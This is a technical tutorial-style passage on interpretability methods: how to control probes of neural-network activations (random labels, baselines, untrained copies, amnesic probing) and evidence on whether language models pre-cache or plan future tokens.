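On activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer hardly improved accuracy on the real tags, but it made the random tags much easier to memorise. Reducing it to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points.

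A control task for couplets could pair each first-line ending with a random rhyme word. The figures in this example are invented:

| Probe | Real rhyme words | Random rhyme words | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| One hidden layer | 64% | 57% | 7 points |

The second probe is more accurate, but its result is weaker evidence about the network because it does nearly as well on pairs unrelated to rhyme. The control works only if the same endings appear in the training and test sets. If every test ending is new, memorising pairs doesn't help, so any probe will fail the control task.

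Random labels should preserve any shortcut the researcher suspects the probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Early positions worked more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting only position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average AUROC of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than position.

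*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling language. In real sentences "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal probe for that task would simply memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity gave the wrong result. Its method, which trains a prompt instead of a separate classifier, scored 74% on random tags and so looked like the least selective option, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the answers.

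Another check is to vary the size of the probe. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies it to GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on a navigation task with four possible moves. After the model had reasoned, a two-layer probe predicted its next move 66% of the time and a one-layer probe 51%. A four-layer probe was not consistently better, which the paper takes as evidence that the probe was not itself solving the navigation task. This evidence is fairly weak, since overfitting may also make larger probes do worse.

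### Measuring effort and usable information

Accuracy does not reveal how hard a probe had to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead count the bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations. In the simpler of their two methods, the sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a probe, at a cost of log₂ K bits each for K possible outcomes. Both sides then train the same probe on those examples, use it to encode the next block of labels, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

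L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in the next block | their activations)

where pᵢ is the probe after the i-th round of training. If the activations have a clear relation to the labels, the probe learns it from a few examples and the code is short. Memorising unrelated pairs takes many more examples and produces a long code.

On ELMo's lowest layer, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). Description length ranked the two tasks correctly, at 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer, and accuracy ranked the tasks wrongly for eight of them, while description length was correct for all ten.

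There is also a theoretical reason to be careful with the word "information". A deterministic network's activations cannot contain more information about the rhyme, in Shannon's sense, than the prompt does. What the network can do is make that information easier to read. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message, which contains everything about the sender's plans but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. They define information relative to a set V of predictors that the reader may use:

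H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any f in V can reach

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f assigns to outcome y given input x. If V contains only linear probes, H_V(Y | X) is the lowest loss a linear probe can achieve. Processing X can increase V-information, as decryption does, but cannot increase Shannon information.

A researcher can therefore compare the V-information in an activation with that in the raw prompt. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a couplet can end in any of four equally likely words, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. A linear probe has a loss of 1.7 bits on the prompt's word vectors and 0.8 bits on the activation. The V-information is then 0.3 bits for the prompt and 1.2 bits for the activation, so the network has made 0.9 more bits usable by a linear probe.

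### When the present already predicts the future

A chess position or the opening of a story limits what is likely to follow, so a probe can predict later moves or events even if the network does not look ahead. The most direct control is a second probe trained to predict the same labels from the raw input alone.

For text, a common baseline is a TF-IDF classifier, which gives most weight to words that are frequent in one text but rare in the others. *Why2Speak* reports that probes applied before a model's reasoning beat such a classifier only modestly, while probes applied afterwards beat it by a wide margin. The early probes are therefore poor evidence that the model had decided before reasoning.

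How much a probe gains over a baseline depends on the property it predicts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports 98.2% accuracy for a probe that predicts whether a question concerns events after the model's training data ends. Text features alone reached about 95%, because the questions mention years. When predicting whether the answer would be correct, the probe gained at most 3 points over the best baseline, which was within the noise. When predicting whether the model would refuse or invent an answer, it gained 7.4 points. The paper's explanation is that refusing is the model's own decision, so its activations must encode it, but they need not encode whether its answer is correct.

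The gain also depends on the strength of the baseline. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's activations over the first 48 tokens of reasoning can predict whether it will answer a logic question correctly. Adding these activations to simple surface features, which alone did little better than guessing, raised the AUROC by 0.243. The advantage over a TF-IDF classifier was 0.118. When the baseline also included the activation at the end of the prompt, the gain fell to 0.049, so much of the information the probe used was available before the reasoning began. For this reason, *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model saw test questions in training, requires controls with random labels and with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences.

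With agents, the baseline for a probe may be as simple as a step count. In *Plans Fade Fast* (2026), a probe predicted the effect, at later steps, of swapping an agent's written plan. The probe explained 85% of the variation in this effect on new tasks, but the number of steps since the swap explained 58% by itself.

### A worked example with chess moves

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chess network represents its next move but one, and trains a probe to predict the square that this later move will go to. The researcher tests it on 1,000 positions. These figures are invented too:

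| What the probe sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a random guess among 64 squares) | 1.6% |
| The board | 55% |
| The board and the network's immediate move | 57% |
| The network's activations | 58% |

Compared with guessing, 58% looks like strong evidence of look-ahead, but a probe that sees only the board does nearly as well. Both probes saw the same test positions, so the researcher should count the cases where they differ. If only the activation probe is right in b = 90 positions and only the board probe is right in c = 60, the difference is (b − c)/n = 3 points, and its standard error is

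√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n ≈ 1.2 points

The 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 5.4 points. The activations probably do add something, but not much.

Even this small gain may not come from looking ahead. Any chess network must represent the move it is about to make, and that move often makes the later ones easy to guess, as when a recapture follows a capture. A fairer baseline therefore includes the immediate move, which reduces the gain to one point. The activation probe has thus provided almost no evidence that the network looks ahead. The network may still do so, since the gain could be small because the board probe is itself good at predicting moves.

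*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes linear probes trained on an agent that plays Sokoban. Probes on all of a layer's activations predicted the agent's actions one to ten steps ahead only slightly better than probes on the raw observation did. The agent did have a plan, but its activations represented how the agent and the boxes would move across particular squares, rather than an ordered list of actions. The paper takes the weak result to rule out only the hypothesis that the agent plans by forming such a list.

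A probe can also pass these tests. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an image generator fine-tuned to draw its next chess move. Probes on its activations predicted two later moves better than any baseline, including one given the board and the correct first move. Probes on activations from before the chess training did only about as well as the board description, so the extra information came from that training.

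### Untrained networks and chance findings

An untrained copy of a network has the same architecture but random weights. Its activations still contain the input in scrambled form, so a probe can often recover a good deal from them. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports that probes on a molecule-designing network scored 0.586 for a molecule's drug-likeness, while probes on an untrained copy scored 0.581.

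*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" activity because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper proposes comparing a trained network with B randomised copies:

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

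With 20 copies of the network, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.01. Each copy needs new random weights and a new probe, but the copy itself needs no training.

The paper applies this test to BERT, a language model from Google. Probes for whether a film review was positive or negative beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 randomised copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The other layers can still contain this information, because the control measures what training added, and much of the information is already in the vectors for individual words and survives random processing.

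Planning studies have also used untrained networks as a control. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), a probe for the third move in a sequence was right only 15% of the time on an untrained copy of Leela Chess Zero, far below its accuracy on the trained network. A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), found notably higher scores on a random network for the first and second moves than for later ones, so each distance into the future needs its own baseline.

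Similar probe accuracy on trained and untrained networks is not always conclusive. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained version. But selectivity was 31.4 points for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one, which suggests the probe relied less on memorised words with the trained layer.

Some outcomes are also easy to predict because they are common. For ordinary text, Ma and Rui compared their probes with a baseline that used only how often each token occurs. For couplets, a stricter baseline would use the most common rhyme for each first-line ending. Frequency may also explain scores that barely change with how far ahead the predicted token is. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), probes on a small model trained on an artificial grammar clearly beat random sampling only for the next token, and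 their accuracy was roughly flat for later tokens. The paper draws no conclusion about planning from these results.

Finally, researchers often test many layers and positions and report only the best result. With 32 layers and 10 positions there are 320 probes, and about 16 would pass a 5% significance test by chance. One remedy is to compare the trained network's best score with the best score from each randomised copy, so that every score in the comparison is the highest of 320.

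### Holding the cue fixed

A stricter test is to keep the cue the same and check whether the probe can predict which rhyme the network will produce. If every first line ends in "grab it", the sound of the cue cannot explain why a probe predicts "rabbit" for one couplet and "habit" for another.

To get both endings at the line break, a researcher needs different first lines that end in the same word. Sampling several continuations of one prompt doesn't work there, because the activation at the line break depends only on the prompt and is identical in every sample. A researcher can use that method only after the samples have diverged. Both methods need a text baseline, because the rest of the first line can hint at the ending, and the words written by the time samples diverge may reveal it.

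*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* compares how well activations and visible features predict whether an answer is correct. Across different questions, a classifier that saw only visible features did about as well as the activations. When comparing two answers to the same question, the activations still carried a signal about correctness.

### Information that the network does not use

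A probe can pass all these controls and still read something that plays no part in the network's behaviour. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They selected about 70,000 sentence pairs from a standard dataset, all with both sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. They trained one set of networks on these pairs and another on an equally large sample of mixed tenses, then probed both for tense.

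The results were almost the same for both kinds of training. In the simplest network, which adds up word vectors, the probe was 82.2% accurate after past-tense training and 82.4% after mixed training. Much of the information came from the word vectors the networks were given at the start. With random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 61% for both kinds of training, still above the 50% expected from guessing. In another experiment with strings of letters, the networks encoded whether a string contained "c" even when its presence was noise.

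Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use more directly by removing a property from the activations and measuring the damage. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the direction that the probe uses. For a probe with a single weight vector w, this means replacing each activation h with h − (w·h / w·w)w.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always giving the commonest label.
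4. Let the network finish its task with the altered activations.

The repetition matters because a property may be readable along many directions. Ablating a single direction is therefore not a test of necessity, as the subtitle of *Refit the Probe* (2026) states.

Any large change to the activations might harm the model's performance, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. They applied both changes to BERT's final layer and measured how often it correctly identified visible words in a sentence. Without any change, it was right about 94% of the time.

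| Property | Probe accuracy | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe identified where phrases start with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer, yet removing this information did not harm the model's performance. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much performance fell when the property was removed.

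BERT may still use phrase boundaries, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may have already done so. On BERT's training task, guessing hidden words, removing information about where phrases end lowered its score by about 1.5 points. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find. A null result therefore applies only to the layer and task tested, and the same limits hold when a researcher removes a predicted rhyme from the activations at a line break.

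### When the wrong label hides the information

The best-known false negative of this kind involves Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip their opponent's. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. Its training data did not include the board, but nonlinear probes could read the state of every square from its activations. Linear probes failed, so the representation appeared to be nonlinear.

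Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the labels were at fault. The earlier probes had classified each square as black, white or empty. Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it was:

| Method | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on an untrained network | 37% |
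| Commonest state of each square at that point in the game | 61.8% |
| Linear probe, black or white | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe, black or white | 98.7% |
| Linear probe, mine or yours | 99.6% |

Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for the opponent's, and let s be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when m × s = +1. If the network stores m and s separately, a linear probe cannot recover the colour, because no weighted sum of two numbers gives their product. The nonlinear probe has a hidden layer that can compute the product, so it succeeded by doing part of the computation itself.

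The table also shows that an untrained network can be too easy a baseline. A linear probe for black and white looks much more impressive next to the untrained network's 37% than next to the 61.8% from simple counts.

To check that the network used the "mine" and "yours" directions, Nanda and colleagues added them to its activations to change the colour of a disc. The average number of errors in its predicted moves, judged against the altered board, fell from 2.72 to 0.10. This check was needed because some networks encode the board state without using it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a one-layer version of Othello-GPT also represented the board linearly and made legal moves about 95% of the time, but changing this representation did not affect its moves in the expected way. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025)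 found board representations in seven language models trained on the game, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5.

Researchers can make the same mistake with plans, as the Sokoban agent shows. Before concluding that a network has no plan, they should try labels that match how the network might divide up the problem.

### An order for the controls

It makes sense to run the cheap controls first, since a failure may make the expensive ones unnecessary.

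1. **Outcome frequencies, overall and for each cue.** If the probe does no better than these counts, it may know only which outcomes are common.
2. **Random labels that follow the suspected shortcut.** If the probe does almost as well on these, it may have memorised its answers. Use a smaller probe or measure description length.
3. **The raw input, plus the network's immediate next step.** If a probe on these does as well, the activations provide no evidence that the network computed anything about the later outcome.
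4. **Untrained copies of the network.** If they score as high, the result probably reflects the architecture and the input, not anything the network learned. Compare selectivity before ruling out a learned representation.
5. **The best score among all the sites tested.** If randomised copies often match it, the finding may be due to chance.
6. **A fixed cue with varying outcomes.** If the probe fails here, it was probably reading the cue and not the network's choice.
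7. **Other labels, and a small nonlinear probe.** These are for a probe that finds nothing. If they fail too, these probes cannot read the outcome at that site, but the network may still represent it elsewhere or in another form.
8. **Removal or replacement of the information.** If the output does not change, the network may not use the information at that site, or it may have another copy.

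## Why information about the future is there: pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Developers train language models to predict the next token, yet Pal and colleagues and others have found information about later tokens in the models' activations. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) test two explanations. In **pre-caching**, the network computes something at one position because it will help with later predictions, even if it doesn't help with the current one. With **breadcrumbs**, the network computes something because it helps with the current prediction, and later positions can use it too.

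Suppose a network is partway through a French poem. Recognising that the text is French helps it predict the next word and every word after that, so this information is a breadcrumb. If the network also keeps a running count of syllables, it is pre-caching, because the count may be no help with the next word but very useful several words later, when the line has to end.

### How training rewards work for later tokens

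A transformer uses the same weights θ at every position. To separate the sources of the training signal, imagine that each position i has its own copy, θᵢ. Let ℓⱼ be the average loss at position j, which for text is the average of −log p for the correct next token. Attention only looks back, so ℓⱼ depends on the copies up to θⱼ and on none of the later ones. The total loss is

ℓ = ℓ₁(θ₁) + ℓ₂(θ₁, θ₂) + … + ℓₙ(θ₁, …, θₙ)

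Write ∇ᵢℓⱼ for the gradient of the loss at position j with respect to the weights at position i. It describes how the loss at j would respond to small changes in what the network does at i. The copies are really one set of weights, so by the chain rule their gradients add up:

∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∇ᵢℓⱼ, where j runs from i to n

For a text with three positions, the terms are:

| | Loss at position 1 | Loss at position 2 | Loss at position 3 |
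|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at position 1 | ∇₁ℓ₁ | ∇₁ℓ₂ | ∇₁ℓ₃ |
| Weights at position 2 | 0 | ∇₂ℓ₂ | ∇₂ℓ₃ |
| Weights at position 3 | 0 | 0 | ∇₃ℓ₃ |

The diagonal terms improve each position's own prediction. The off-diagonal terms, where i is less than j, reward pre-caching by changing the computation at an earlier position so that a later prediction improves.

### Myopic training, the myopia gap and the local bonus

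Wu and colleagues removed the off-diagonal terms, which they call myopic training, and measured how much worse the network became. When position j attends to an earlier position i, the training program treats the activations at i as fixed numbers, so the loss at j cannot change how the network computes them. The loss at j still trains the weights that position j uses to read those activations. A myopic network can therefore learn to use information from earlier positions, but training never rewards it for storing information there for later positions to use.

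Formally, weights θ̃ are myopic if

θ̃ minimises Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ) over all θ

The last argument of each ℓᵢ is the copy used at position i, and the earlier copies stay fixed at θ̃. The condition is that no other weights would make better predictions from the past activations that θ̃ produces. Minimising the loss at each position with all the copies equal would not be myopic, because changing θ would also change the earlier activations.

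The **myopia gap** compares the best myopic network with the best network of any kind:

gap = (lowest ℓ(θ̃, …, θ̃) for any myopic θ̃) − (lowest ℓ(θ, …, θ) for any θ)

A large gap means the architecture needs pre-caching to do well on this data, while a small one means breadcrumbs are nearly enough. The gap is therefore a property of the architecture and dataset, not of any particular trained network.

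For a particular network with weights θ*, Wu and colleagues define the **local myopia bonus**:

bonus(θ*) = highest value over θ of Σᵢ [ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*) − ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*, θ)]

The bonus is the amount by which a second network could beat the original at predicting the next token. The second network reads the original's activations at all earlier positions but makes the present prediction itself. Because nothing later depends on its work, it can devote all its capacity to the next token. If the original gives up much of its present accuracy to prepare for later tokens, the bonus will be large.

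Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training converges to myopic weights under certain conditions, including that the loss is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point). A real transformer's loss is not strongly convex, so a transformer trained this way only approximates the definition of myopic weights.

### Tasks that need pre-caching

To check that transformers can learn to pre-cache at all, Wu and colleagues built a task that is very hard without it. At each position n the network receives a random number xₙ, drawn from a normal distribution, and a switch zₙ that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It must output

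yₙ = zₙ [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ)xₙ

The network only has to copy xₙ when the switch is off, but it needs the sum of ten sines from the ten previous positions when the switch is on. The value sin(10xₙ) is never part of the answer at position n, so computing it there can only help at later positions.

A two-layer transformer could solve this by computing sin(10xₙ) at every position in the first layer, then using attention in the second layer to add up the ten earlier values. Without pre-caching, it would have to fetch ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines in one layer, which is much harder for a network of the same size.

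Wu and colleagues trained networks both ways on 30 million sequences. The table shows the loss divided by p and the probability that no later answer needs a given sine, (1 − p)¹⁰. A network that always answered zero would score 1.26.

| p | Chance that a sine is never needed | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
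| 1.0 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

Ordinary training nearly solved the task, even when most of the prepared values went to waste. Myopic training did little better than answering zero.

In the ordinary networks, linear probes found sin(10xₙ) in the activation at position n after the first layer, but none of the earlier sines. After the second layer, they found the earlier sines as well. The probes could not have computed the sines themselves, because xₙ and sin(10xₙ) have almost no linear correlation. This is unusually clean evidence of pre-caching, but the task was designed to require pre-caching.

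Multiplication is a more natural example. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the GPT-2 architecture on 10 million products of numbers with up to eight digits, writing the digits in reverse order and padding short numbers with zeros. On products of a four-digit and an eight-digit number, ordinary training reached 99% accuracy and myopic training reached 26%. Both were perfect or nearly perfect when either number had at most three digits, so the need for pre-caching depended on the difficulty of the problem.

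Wu and colleagues then trained on numbers of up to five digits and varied the padding. Extra zeros add no information, but they give the network more positions at which to compute something for later. Padding to ten digits instead of five improved the ordinary network, which then got 99% of the hardest products right, but the myopic network's accuracy on them fell from 39% to 5%. They suggest that training didn't reward the myopic network for using the extra positions, while the longer input made the relevant digits harder to find.

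### Ordinary text

For natural language, Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens:

| Network | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic (reads the ordinary network's past activations) | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, so the myopic network gave the correct token about 11% less probability on average (a geometric mean). It still got 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text. On longer passages from books, it did slightly better than the ordinary network at the very beginning, then fell behind as the earlier text grew longer. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small language models carry forward.

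The gap alone shows that pre-caching is dispensable, but not how much of it the ordinary network does. Wu and colleagues point out that the gap combines two opposing effects. A myopic network predicts the present token better because it ignores later ones, and predicts later tokens worse because it has prepared nothing for them. A gap of 0.12 could come from an improvement of 0.02 on the present token and a deterioration of 0.14 on later ones, or from an improvement of 1.00 and a deterioration of 1.12. In the second case, ordinary training would be putting a great deal of capacity into pre-caching for a small net benefit.

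The local bonus is estimated at 3.28 − 3.26 = 0.02, so the ordinary GPT-2 apparently gives up very little present accuracy to help with later tokens. But the estimate relies on a second network, whose training may not have found the best possible weights, so the true bonus could be larger. The bonus also doesn't capture any pre-caching that a network with spare capacity could do without making its present prediction worse.

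An average over all tokens can also hide preparation that matters only occasionally. If one token in a hundred depends on pre-caching, and its loss rises by 3 without it, the average loss rises by only 0.03. Planned rhymes, for example, would be rare in most training text. Passages of 64 tokens are also too short to show preparation over longer distances.

Wu and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of open language models, at eight sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The myopia gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upwards, and they suggest that the larger models prepare for the future in a way that small ones cannot. But these runs started from ordinary pretrained models and continued training, with or without the off-diagonal terms, on 10 million short passages. The myopic versions therefore began with whatever pre-cached features the originals had, and may have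 kept some of them, which would make the gap too small. They may also have lost features they relied on without having time to learn replacements, which would make it too large. The trend with size is suggestive, but confirming it would require myopic training from scratch at each size.

The GPT-2 result is poor evidence about current models. GPT-2 and the Pythia models are several years old, and even the largest Pythia model is much smaller than the 14-billion-parameter model in which Hanna and Ameisen found reliable planning in the choice between "a" and "an".

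### Later measurements

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third explanation. Since a transformer uses the same weights everywhere, a feature that is useful at one position may also appear at others where it has no use. They call this circuit sharing. For any activation, they divide the gradient into three parts:

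- **direct**, which passes through the activation to the loss on the next token
- **pre-cached**, which passes through it to later losses
- **shared**, which does not pass through it but changes the weights that compute it

They then repeated a network's training with the same data and random seed, and measured how far each part moved a feature towards its final form. They did this in a network trained on Othello, for squares whose colour did not affect which moves were legal next. The direct part had no detectable effect on how the network represented these squares. The pre-cached part contributed a little (a 95% interval of 0.55 to 3.05 on their scale) and the shared part more (2.93 to 9.91). A network may therefore represent a future outcome at a line break even though training never rewarded it for doing so there. Myopic training does not remove circuit sharing, so information that is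 still present after myopic training need not be useful for the next token.

Rofin and colleagues also trained small language models on TinyStories. The loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 without, a much larger gap than in GPT-2. The gaps are not directly comparable, because their myopic training also stopped later losses from training the weights that prepare earlier activations for attention to read. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well on both kinds of model, so simple syntax did not need pre-caching. In the middle layers, pre-caching contributed to a feature for how far through the story a token was.

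For models that are too expensive to retrain, they propose a measure that needs only the finished network:

1. Find a place where a feature is strongly active and set it to zero there.
2. Measure how much the predicted probabilities change at each later position, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
3. Divide the sum of the changes for later tokens by the change for the next token.

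A high ratio suggests a pre-cached feature, and a low one suggests a direct feature. Rofin and colleagues calculated the ratio for 14,565 features in Gemma 2 2B. The features with the highest ratios mostly concerned code, such as class and method definitions, but some code features had very low ratios.

Rofin and colleagues then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead, and checked which features these maps relied on. At every distance, features with high ratios contributed less than features with low ones. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. The result suggests that most of what a linear probe can recover about later tokens in ordinary text is a by-product of predicting the next one. But it is a correlation across thousands of features, so a few features used for planning would hardly affect it.

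Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, tested whether present and future predictions compete for the same activations. They inserted an extra position after every token, so that one position could make the prediction while the other stored information for later. This lowered the loss by 0.042 in a model with 53 million parameters and by 0.068 in one with 1.7 billion. Part of the improvement came from the extra computation, since a control with the same extra position but no separation of roles also beat the standard transformer. Separation improved on this control by only about 0.02 at every size, so the competition seems to be real but small.

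*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that a single prediction depends on a few dozen components, and tests whether the rest of the activity at that position is preparation for later tokens by removing it. Keeping only those few dozen components harmed later predictions about as much as keeping a random set of the same size. The ratio of the harm in the two cases was 0.98 to 0.99 for predictions 16 to 512 tokens ahead. The paper concludes that the remaining activity is not mainly preparation. This inference is open to question because both versions of the test remove nearly everything at the position, so the harm could be similar even if the removed components had held a lot of information for later tokens.

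### A breadcrumb can be a plan

Wu and colleagues' distinction between pre-caching and breadcrumbs concerns why training produced a computation, whereas a claim about planning concerns what the computation represents and what it causes. So pre-caching is not the same as planning, and breadcrumbs do not rule planning out. Rofin and colleagues treat breadcrumbs as the absence of planning when they attribute look-ahead to breadcrumbs and not to implicit planning.

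In the "an accountant" example, the representation of "accountant" helps the model predict the next token, "an". The diagonal terms alone could have trained this representation, so it counts as a breadcrumb, but it may still be a plan for the later word. Hanna and Ameisen note that Wu and colleagues focus on representations that do not help with the next token.

Backward planning makes this overlap likely, because a representation that shapes the words leading up to an outcome will often improve the prediction of the next word. A "rabbit" feature that helped predict every word of the second line would look like a direct feature by Rofin and colleagues' measure, even though it would be a clear case of planning.

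Pre-caching does not imply a plan. In the synthetic task, the network stores sin(10xₙ) for later use, but this number is used to compute several later answers and is not an outcome that the network is working towards. The size of the myopia gap is therefore not evidence for or against planning.

### Why training on given text weakens the pressure to plan

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that **teacher forcing**, the usual way of training language models, can prevent them from learning to plan. The network predicts each token of a training text from the true tokens before it rather than from its own output, and those true tokens may give away the rest of the answer.

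One example is a path-finding task on a graph with a central start node and several arms, one of which ends at the goal. The network receives a shuffled list of connections, the start and the goal, and must write out the path from start to goal. Only the first step is difficult, because it depends on which arm leads to the goal. An easy method is to trace the path back from the goal and then write it in reverse.

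With teacher forcing, the network can predict every node after the first by finding the previous node in the list and copying the one it leads to. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions. Once the network has learned the cheat, predicting the later nodes no longer helps it learn to trace the path backwards. The only feedback left comes from the first node, and it doesn't reward a partly correct method. If the method has l steps with C candidate operations each, the network may have to search Cˡ combinations.

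They trained several networks on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. Apart from the graphs with 20 arms, which were hard to fit even in training, the networks learned the training examples but did no better on new ones than picking an arm at random:

| Arms | Accuracy on new graphs | Random choice of arm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48–50% | 50% |
| 5 | 19–20% | 20% |
| 10 | 8–10% | 10% |

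When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first node, the networks followed that arm to its end at least 96% of the time, as expected if they were using the cheat. When the researchers reversed the target path to start at the goal, accuracy on the same graphs rose to between 96% and 100%, so the networks were capable of doing the task.

They also trained networks with the earlier nodes of the answer hidden, which made the cheat impossible. GPT-2 Large then reached about 98% or more on four of six types of graph and failed completely on the other two. Smaller networks mostly failed. On a graph where GPT-2 Large succeeded, it learned the later nodes first, which suggests that it worked backwards from the goal. If so, it had to compute the rest of the path before it could write the first node correctly.

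Teacher forcing leaves the off-diagonal gradient terms in place but can make them very small. Once the network predicts a later token almost perfectly from the true text before it, the loss ℓⱼ is close to zero and so is the gradient ∇ᵢℓⱼ. Training then does almost nothing to encourage earlier preparation for that token.

The same applies to the last word of a couplet. When the training text already contains "His hunger was like a starving", the network can find "rabbit" from the context and the rhyme, so the loss on that word gives it little reason to choose the word earlier, at the line break. The words in between could give it a stronger reason, because a network that guesses how the line will end can predict "hunger" and "starving" better, and the diagonal terms reward this directly. The path-finding task has only one such token, the first node, and "an accountant" has only the article.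 Longer text may contain many words that hint at what the writer had in mind, so a network that fails on the graphs need not fail on ordinary prose.

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on novels would learn to resolve plots without learning to prepare for the resolution, and so would write arbitrary twists. They concede that they have no formal proof, did not test very large models, and do not know whether the problem affects everyday text generation. Their argument also applies only to training on existing text. Many models are now trained afterwards with reinforcement learning, which can reward a whole response that the model wrote itself, and so can reward a first step for leading to a good response.

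Work from 2025 confirms the failure on the original task. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports chance-level results on graphs of several sizes. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) notes that this kind of transformer can in principle represent a solution, but leaves open whether teacher forcing can find it. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes training a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. This helped on the path-finding task when the number of training graphs was limited, though the paper does not present the result as conclusive.

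Another remedy is to train the network to predict several tokens at once. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found that this worked better than next-token training on path-finding, the number puzzle Countdown and logic problems. They also prove that multi-token training leads a simplified two-layer transformer to attend to the goal first and then trace the path backwards. Monea and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3 among the models that use a multi-token objective. Results from models trained only on the next token may therefore underestimate how much planning multi-token models do.

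## Reading out a plan whose content is not known in advance

A probe can only output the labels it was trained on. If a researcher trains one to tell "rabbit" from "habit" and the network is planning some third word, the probe will still output "rabbit" or "habit". This is a serious limit when checking a model for hidden intentions, because the researcher may not know what to look for. Several other tools return words, passages or features that nobody listed beforehand, but these results have no test score and are easy to overinterpret.

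### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

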